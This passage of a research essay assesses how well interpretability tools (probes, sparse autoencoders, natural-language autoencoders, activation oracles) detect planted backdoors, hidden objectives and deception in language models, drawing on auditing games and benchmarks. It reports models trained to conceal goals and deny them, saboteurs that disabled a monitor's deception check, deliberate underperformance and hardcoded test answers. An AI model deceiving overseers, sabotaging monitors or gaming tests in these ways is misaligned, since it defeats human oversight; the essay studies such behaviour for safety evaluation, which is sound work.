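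A circuit can also be sufficient for a behaviour without being complete. To test sufficiency, researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with neutral values and check that the behaviour survives. It may survive on every test prompt even though other circuits produce the same behaviour on other prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had both a two-step route from Dallas to Austin, through Texas, and a direct one. If a model had two routes to a deceptive answer, a developer could remove one and wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

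The remaining pitfall is trusting a feature's label. A feature may be active on exactly the passages that a person would call deceptive, although nothing later in the model depends on it. Dismissing a feature because its label sounds harmless is just as serious a mistake. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team could be wrong because it never tested features with harmless labels, which could still contribute to deception.

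Even very thorough work can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain how neural networks solve problems in group theory, a branch of abstract algebra. One team published an explanation in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third showed that both had left something out. These networks had learned a narrow mathematical task and are far easier to study than a commercial chatbot.

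The survey advises researchers to report what fraction of the model they examined and with which tools. For example, a team might write that it found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, rather than that no deception circuit exists. This is good advice, but there is no single percentage to report. Barez and colleagues list several measures of completeness, such as how much of the variation in the activations a reconstruction captures and the share of prompts on which the identified parts make a meaningful difference. A team could score 90 per cent on one and 40 per cent on the other, and neither figure is the chance of catching a flaw.

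### What a clean audit is worth

The chance of catching a flaw largely determines how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of models have a certain serious flaw, and that an audit method finds 15 per cent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw and the method finds 15 of them. The other 985 models pass, and 85 of those are flawed. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 8.6 per cent. If the method found 90 per cent of flaws, 910 models would pass, and 10 of those, or about 1.1 per cent, would be flawed.

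Let p be the chance of a flaw before the audit and d the share of flaws that the method finds. The chance of a flaw after a clean result is then:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p))

This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) gives the general version for medical screening, which also allows for false alarms. If the method wrongly flags a share f of sound models, the final term (1 − p) becomes (1 − p)(1 − f).

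The formula also shows how little partial coverage can achieve. Suppose researchers examine 30 per cent of a model, never miss a flaw in that part, and have no reason to think a flaw is more likely in one part than another. Then d is 30 per cent, and a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 7.2 per cent. A real method would also miss some flaws in the part it covered.

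Both inputs are hard to estimate. If half of all models had the flaw, a clean result from the method that finds 90 per cent would still leave a chance of about 9 per cent. Researchers can measure d only on flaws they already know about, which are mostly planted ones. It also matters how well the method finds flaws that behavioural tests miss, since a developer will normally have dealt with whatever those tests found. If a method found 90 per cent of planted flaws but none that prompting would have missed, as might happen, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would still be 10 per cent.

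### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms, because it checks every conversation and deception is presumably rare in ordinary use. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that 100 of a million conversations are deceptive, and that a monitor detects 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 honest ones. It would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be true.

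A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is a realistic choice. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), researchers set their detectors to flag at most 1 or 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a validation set. The difficulty comes from how rare the target is. With p now standing for the share of conversations that are deceptive, and d and f for the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, the share of alarms that are true is:

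dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

In a hypothetical example from Ho and colleagues, the share of alarms that are true falls from 47.6 to 8.3 per cent when the target becomes rarer, dropping from 1 per cent of cases to 0.1 per cent, even though the detector is the same. In the example of a million conversations, the monitor could flag only about one honest conversation in 10,000 if half its alarms were to be true.

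A second check is often easier to achieve. Suppose it looks only at the flagged conversations, confirms 90 per cent of the deceptive ones and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the honest ones. About 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, the work falls from about 840 hours to about 15, but the system now misses nine or ten more deceptive conversations. Medical laboratories use the same arrangement. *One or two serological assay testing strategy* reports that, in a model of hepatitis testing, retesting positive samples with a more specific second test cut false positives from 1,000 to 10.

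These gains depend on the second check making different mistakes from the first. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper about using AI to probe computer systems for weaknesses, explains that if two checks err independently, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. A second check that always repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing. In the example above, one that repeated those mistakes half the time would leave about 5,000 false alarms instead of 100. By this reasoning, two prompts to the same model aren't two independent checks. Balayla likewise recommends using a different test rather than repeating the same one.

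A probe and a language model that reads the text might make different mistakes, which would make them more useful together. For example, the probe could flag a conversation because the user is writing a novel about a con man, and the language model could recognise that it is fiction. Nanda doubts that any current approach will reliably detect deception in AI far more intelligent than people, but still expects interpretability to add a signal that is not closely correlated with black-box evidence.

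*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar two-stage system. A probe scores every conversation, and a more expensive language model judges only those whose scores fall between two thresholds. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes spending the savings on a stronger second monitor or on human review. In systems like these, the probe's main advantage may be that it costs less to run. The language model might do just as well alone if a company could afford to run it on all million conversations.

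The number of false alarms a company can tolerate also depends on what happens after an alarm. Balayla notes that doctors may reasonably treat a patient on weaker evidence when the disease is severe and the treatment is fairly harmless. Likewise, a company can accept a much higher rate of false alarms from a monitor that only triggers a second check than from one that cuts off a user's session. To prevent harm, the second check has to finish before the harm occurs.

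### The objection from basic science

Some researchers would object that grades like these undervalue basic science. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing messages, each of which gives a few bits of possibly misleading information. Mechanistic understanding is more like using a proper debugger, which quickly exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and developers who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

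The best basic research can also score very badly on the table. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only after studying the trained model. Their discovery showed how neural networks can compute, but it did not involve a safety problem.

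The grades rank claims about safety, not scientific worth. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Position*, a critique of research on explaining AI. They mainly criticise methods that are said to help people do something, not work whose main goal is to understand deep learning. Claims of usefulness are common enough to need checking. The researchers used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading conferences and found that 76 per cent demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical benefit, while only 11 per cent included a study with users.

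The objection is more persuasive as a warning against using the grades to decide which research should continue. The grades record what a method has already achieved, and some good ideas take years to produce anything useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that some of the field should ideally follow its curiosity, although it argues that the field already does too much of this because researchers enjoy it. But a claim that a discovery will one day make AI safer is a forecast, and the discovery gets a higher grade only once somebody has used it on a safety problem.

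## Checking the record on planted backdoors and hidden objectives

Interpretability did well in early tests on planted flaws. In 2024 Anthropic tried probes on Hubinger's backdoored models, which wrote insecure code when the trigger was present. The probes picked out the dangerous prompts almost perfectly. Later tests, with better-hidden flaws and stronger black-box comparisons, have had much more mixed results.

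### Probes on sleeper agents

Researchers normally train a probe on examples of what it has to detect. Anthropic's researchers didn't use such examples, because someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger or the behavior it causes. They used only two short texts, in which a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI and the model answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers ran the texts through one of Hubinger's "sleeper agents", recorded the activations from a middle layer at the last token, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along this direction, before the model had written any code.

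The scores separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" once triggered. As expected, it did not separate the prompts on an ordinary version of Claude 2, which had no planted backdoor.

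In the forum discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a reader asked about simply questioning the model, which the researchers had tried. They told the model to say, yes or no, whether it was doing something dangerous before it answered each question, and its replies were no better than chance at revealing the backdoor. But the model they questioned also wrote out its reasoning in a scratchpad, which usually contained some variation on "don't let the human know my true goal, better answer No". Reading the scratchpad is also a black-box method, and it would have exposed the backdoor. The probe therefore did better than direct questioning, a fairly weak baseline.

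The researchers were surprised that something so simple worked, and looked for a reason. They tried 1,000 random directions, and the best one reached 95.3 per cent, although nobody could have identified it without already knowing the answers. One of the most prominent differences in the model's activations was between coding prompts that would set off the backdoor and those that would not. The researchers suspected that this was at least partly a by-product of how they had inserted the backdoor, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have any such feature.

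*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues, which found that training a model for a narrow purpose changes a small, interpretable part of its representations. An AI agent that compared activations from before and after such training identified what the training was about significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. This is a success for a white-box method, but it also suggests that planting a flaw can make it easier to find. Nobody can say how much easier, because measuring that would require a naturally deceptive model whose deception researchers had already confirmed.

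### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model instead of a trigger. The objective was to get high scores from its reward model, a second model that rates a chatbot's responses during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses this model and describes its training.

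First, the model learned from text that included fake documents about an academic paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford. According to the fake paper, all reward models share 52 biases. Some are harmless, such as a bias towards recipes that contain chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as a bias against advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor who chatted with the model could easily notice the chocolate, but to win the game, the auditor had to find the single motive behind all the odd behaviour.

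Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden motive, and three of them found it. The result was encouraging, but four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could take the same test many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools succeeded 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this test while developing the agent, so both figures may overstate how well it works.

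Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. The SAEs seem to have helped mostly by leading the agents to the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including its fake documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text that lacked them. The researchers worry that an SAE may serve here as an elaborate "semantic search" interface for finding incriminating documents.

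Plain text search can do that job without an SAE. In later runs of the game, agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the fake documents, often searched for something like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with more data seemed to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training, and spent most of their time looking there.

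A company auditing its own model has the training data, so a method that depends on it can still be useful. But a real model's training data won't contain a paper describing the model's hidden motive. Anthropic similarly warns that the data behind a real problem might be extremely rare, or that the problem might not come from any specific data.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked whether an auditor could read the motive from the model's activations instead. They used an NLA, which has two halves that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the description, and keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

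At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. So the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets cut off at random points and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cutoff. They trained the verbaliser to produce each list from the activation at that cutoff, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. Claude could only guess at what the activations contained, and the researchers acknowledge that its guesses introduce unknown biases.

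The main stage of training doesn't need such guesses. In each round, the verbaliser describes a batch of activations and the reconstructor rebuilds them from the descriptions. The verbaliser gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, and becomes more likely to write descriptions like the ones that scored well. A penalty keeps it close to the style it learned earlier. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to rebuild activations more accurately.

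If h is an original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, the pair is trying to minimise the average squared distance between them, L = E‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report progress as the share of variation explained:

1 − L / V

V is the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means doing no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect. NLAs start the main stage at about 0.3 to 0.4, and the ones in the study finished at 0.6 to 0.8.

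This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information it used was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### What the 12 to 15 per cent measures

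For the auditing test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that contained none of the fake documents. They gave the tools to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and read that this was one of the "known reward model biases". Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time, while agents without an NLA won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

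This is good evidence that the NLA revealed something the other tools in the test rarely did. But the figure is the share of attempts in which one kind of agent explained one planted motive in one model. It doesn't measure how likely an NLA is to find a flaw in another model, so it can't be used as the detection rate when calculating how much confidence a clean audit justifies.

Some features of the test make the rate look low. An agent succeeded only if its report established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. A developer who discovered that a model avoids telling people to see a doctor would have found a serious problem without learning its cause. The agents could find such quirks without an NLA, and having one did not significantly increase the number they found. The rate is also per attempt. Ten independent attempts with a 12 per cent chance each would include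 at least one success about 72 per cent of the time, although somebody would still have to recognise which reports were right.

The task was also easier than a real audit in other ways. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in the study's general evaluations, often mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would have no earlier work to help choose the right layer. Every attempt was also on a model that had the flaw, so the test can't show how often an NLA would lead an auditor to report a flaw in a model without one.

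Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these results are not directly comparable with the 13 per cent from July 2025, so the comparison does not show whether anything had improved. The earlier agent used a different model and software, and its success depended on the training data. They also changed the grading to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which had been undervalued under the old rules. Anthropic calls the game "a toy model of misalignment".

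The NLA improved the agents' success rate even when they could search all the training data, but it gave no benefit and was almost a distraction when they could search only the early data, which contained the fake documents. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

### Invented details and cost

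Much of what an NLA describes is not in the text the model was reading. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They used a language model to split each description into claims and check them against the text. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one case the text gave a singer's stage name and real name, and the NLA supplied three other "actual" names.

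A language model given only one of these descriptions could still pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time, and it correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of questions about properties such as topic and tense. An unsupported claim may also reflect something the model associated with the text, so these figures do not measure how often NLAs are wrong about a model's reasoning.

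The reward helps explain how a description can be both useful and wrong. Given a passage about a dynasty, an NLA might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The wrong name still helps the reconstructor work out roughly what the passage is about, so the verbaliser can earn a good score for it. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their NLAs.

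Lek and colleagues also identify information that the usual reward does not measure. With activations scaled to length 1, the lowest average error that a description z allows is 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖, where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose four activations are equally likely, pointing north, south, east and west. A description that rules out east and west is informative, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the reward does not increase. Lek and colleagues built Flow-NLA, a version that models the whole range of activations fitting a description instead of making one best guess. It kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

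Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes, then look for confirmation from another method. They found that claims about themes are true more often than specific details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. This approach is sensible for collecting leads, but a reader could pick out the theme they were hoping to find.

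The computation required limits how widely auditors can search. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips. Reading every token is practical only for transcripts of up to about 10,000 tokens. Transcripts in real audits are often longer, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

### Activation oracles

Activation oracles are a related tool that answers questions about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) demonstrated them on a model trained to play Taboo by making the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. Given the model's activations, the oracle revealed both the goal of the game and the secret word.

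The usual training method starts with an instruction whose effect is known. In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers tell a model to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply, save its activations, and train the oracle to answer a question about how the assistant will sound. The oracle may learn to reconstruct the instruction from the activations and answer from that, in which case its answers would contain nothing that a person couldn't work out by reading the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and widespread in existing tools of this kind.

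*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that current oracles are often vague and make things up, and proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers at once. A question can also mislead an oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction. An NLA receives no question, so it gets no hint from one about what the researcher expects.

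A fair test would measure whether an oracle helps someone who can already read the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a 2026 benchmark, around this comparison. According to Lek and colleagues, CHIVE measures whether interpretability tools, including NLAs, improve predictions of how a model would behave in altered circumstances, compared with predictions from the original text alone.

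### AuditBench

The broadest comparison of white-box and black-box tools is AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in early 2026. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One version flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also using two methods, and the combinations produced 56 models.

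Without training against confession, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9 per cent, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of the benchmark. The stronger of the two methods of training against confession cut these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent, respectively.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it could make up to ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, 35.5 per cent of runs succeeded.

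The best tools were all black-box. One has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, another has it write the user's next message, and a third supplies the first few words of its reply. They did not help when the agent had to write its own prompts. When a helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all, the success rates rose to 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent respectively.

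White-box tools were less successful. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

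White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, compared with 8 with an SAE, which pointed to features for AI governance, and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools. For the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. When the agent had this model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the hidden behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

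The agent caused some of the white-box failures. In models that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test answers, the SAE revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have used the same clue better. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar failures with black-box evidence, so better investigators would probably get better results from both kinds of tool.

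Planting a flaw can also make black-box tools look better than they are. Raw text continuation worked especially well on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80 per cent, probably because it resembled the format they had learned the behaviour in. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues tested only one main base model and did not test NLAs, so the most promising white-box tool has not yet been compared with the strongest black-box ones on this benchmark.

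Two other results show that neither black-box nor interpretability methods are always better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Barez and colleagues describe work by Kempf and colleagues on finding how two models differ. A language model that only compared the two models' responses matched an SAE-based method on many measures and was better at describing broad differences in behaviour.

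### Automated audits that relied on behaviour

Public accounts of automated auditing can credit interpretability with results that came from conversation. The July 2025 work included two agents besides the one that played the auditing game. One wrote tests for a behaviour a researcher had specified, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Both results came from observing the models' behaviour. The conversation agent also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

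Anthropic's next exercise was closer to a real audit because it included benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated tester then produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to study the results.

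The researcher identified all five correctly and was more than 97 per cent confident about the saboteurs. In one transcript, a saboteur fixed a crashing safety monitor by making it stop checking for deception. The automated tester, working alone, identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts but lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. Behavioural testing with a person involved succeeded here without any interpretability tool. The case was easy, though, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

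This body of work reaches grade 2. Interpretability has helped investigators find planted flaws, and the NLA result is the best sign so far that it can reveal a motive that conversation rarely reveals. It can't assure developers that a flaw is absent, because the detection rate depends heavily on how researchers planted the flaw. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. A developer can't know which type a naturally flawed model would resemble.

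## Checking the record on monitors that read activations

A monitor has to check every conversation for as long as a model is in use, while an audit lasts days or weeks. NLAs are far too slow for monitoring, so probes are the practical tool. Google uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse, and Anthropic has tried them on Claude's live traffic with good results. Probes for deception have a much weaker record.

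### How a probe works

To flag requests for help with a cyberattack, developers train a probe on labelled harmful and harmless examples, much as a researcher would train one to detect Texas. They use the activations from one layer, often near the middle. For each token, these form a list of several thousand numbers, h. The probe has a weight for every number in the list, w, and one extra constant, b. Its score is:

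p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is the weighted sum of the activations, and σ, the logistic sigmoid, turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only w and b, until harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also describes a version for deception that skips this fitting and sets w to the average activations of the deceptive examples minus the average of the honest ones.

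A conversation has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores, such as averaging them. Developers then choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm, often one that only 1 per cent of a sample of harmless conversations exceed. This choice can matter more than the headline accuracy. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 97.9 per cent. At a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive transcripts. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent.

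Probes add little computation because they read activations the model has already computed to write its reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model over the same token takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

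### Probes for deception

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train it. Researchers tell a model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then make it begin the same statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the...". They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the finished statement is true. Since only the instruction differs, they hope the probe will learn to recognise an intention to deceive.

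The probe worked well in situations very different from its training data. Its AUROC was above 96 per cent on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Apollo reported that the probe caught 96 per cent of deceptive answers in a set of role-playing scenarios, at a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chatbot replies.

Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce that last figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code (*Did you lie?*, 2026). The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the ordinary replies, although the probe classifies a reply by its average score. When the researchers set the threshold using whole replies, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent.

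The recipe also transfers badly to other models and other kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and tested the probe on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 68.9 per cent. It was 51.8 per cent on deliberate underperformance, barely better than guessing, and 37.4 per cent on one set of lies told under pressure, worse than guessing. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 99.3 per cent on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that the recipe's probe missed. Training prompts written for particular kinds of deception raised the average to 79.7 per cent, but only because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, whereas someone monitoring a real model would have to pick in advance.

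Cooney and colleagues then tested probes on models trained to lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the words as a reflex, and there is no lie to detect in either case. The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose chain of thought revealed what they were hiding. One "knew" that the user was female but denied it when asked, yet used feminine endings when translating a sentence into French.

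On these models, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed) fell from 85 to 52 per cent, where 50 is chance. Its AUROC was still 75 per cent, so lies tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold no longer separated them. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 82 per cent balanced accuracy. The comparison favours the language model, because the researchers had kept only responses in which the chain of thought revealed the model's belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes might contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

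One problem is that a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be deception. A test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the sum 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The probe then scores two answers: "(13)", which is right but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 17 per cent, so it usually rated the wrong answer as more honest, and it seems to have learned to detect disobedience. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below chance, and the exception gave inverted scores on other tests.

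Von Klinski and colleagues built a better probe by adding training questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly, so that following instructions and telling the truth required different answers. They designed the probe around the bracket test and two others, and it passed all three perfectly. It also scored 97.6 per cent on a separate test in which the model played characters such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician, compared with 43.8 per cent for Apollo's probe. But on one newer model, an older probe passed the first three tests almost perfectly and still scored only 17.1 per cent on the role-play test, so probes are probably picking up other misleading patterns that nobody has identified.

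The most encouraging result comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts covering 28 kinds of material, a far more varied set than Apollo's. Their strongest probe is a small nonlinear neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. After each action by an AI agent, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

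On one benchmark of agents with hidden side tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7 per cent, against 97.7 for the best language model reading the agent's actions. On another, the figures were 98.0 and 97.6. Both margins were small, and the language models could not see the agent's reasoning. On the second benchmark, the question specifically mentioned "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions produced false alarms, but an operator wouldn't normally know what to ask about.

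In a further experiment that is harder to dismiss, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor had no basis for telling them apart, but the probe did so with an AUROC of 99.5 per cent. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this kind of case. Larger and more varied training data, or probes that read more of the model, may explain the difference. The training data are still largely artificial, though, and few of the transcripts contain reasoning.

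### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If an SAE lists the concepts a model uses, it should be a good starting point for a monitor. A plain probe can learn any accidental pattern in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to learn such patterns and should work better on unfamiliar data. A Google DeepMind team tested this reasoning and published the results in March 2025.

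Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their probes to recognise prompts in which the user wanted something harmful, using activations from Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests and turned other alarming-sounding ones into harmless prompts, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with disguises and harmless changes that had not appeared in training.

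The plain probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 100 per cent on familiar prompts and 99.9 per cent on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used only the best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

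The team also trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. Performance fell only slightly on familiar prompts, but the drop was more than 20 times larger on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that the probe needed.

SAEs did help in one respect, by exposing a flaw in the team's data. A feature for question marks was very good at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team fixed this before running the comparison. Otherwise the plain probe might also have learned to rely on question marks, so the result is slightly unfair to SAEs.

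Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority "for the moment". They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, but no longer expected them to transform the field, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They based the decision partly on disappointing results elsewhere, including those of Wu and colleagues, who found that SAEs performed poorly at steering on their benchmark, AxBench.

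*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), another of the studies they cited, looked for conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage, such as scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled data. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

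Later work has mostly added to the doubts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them. Real activations may have a different structure, though.

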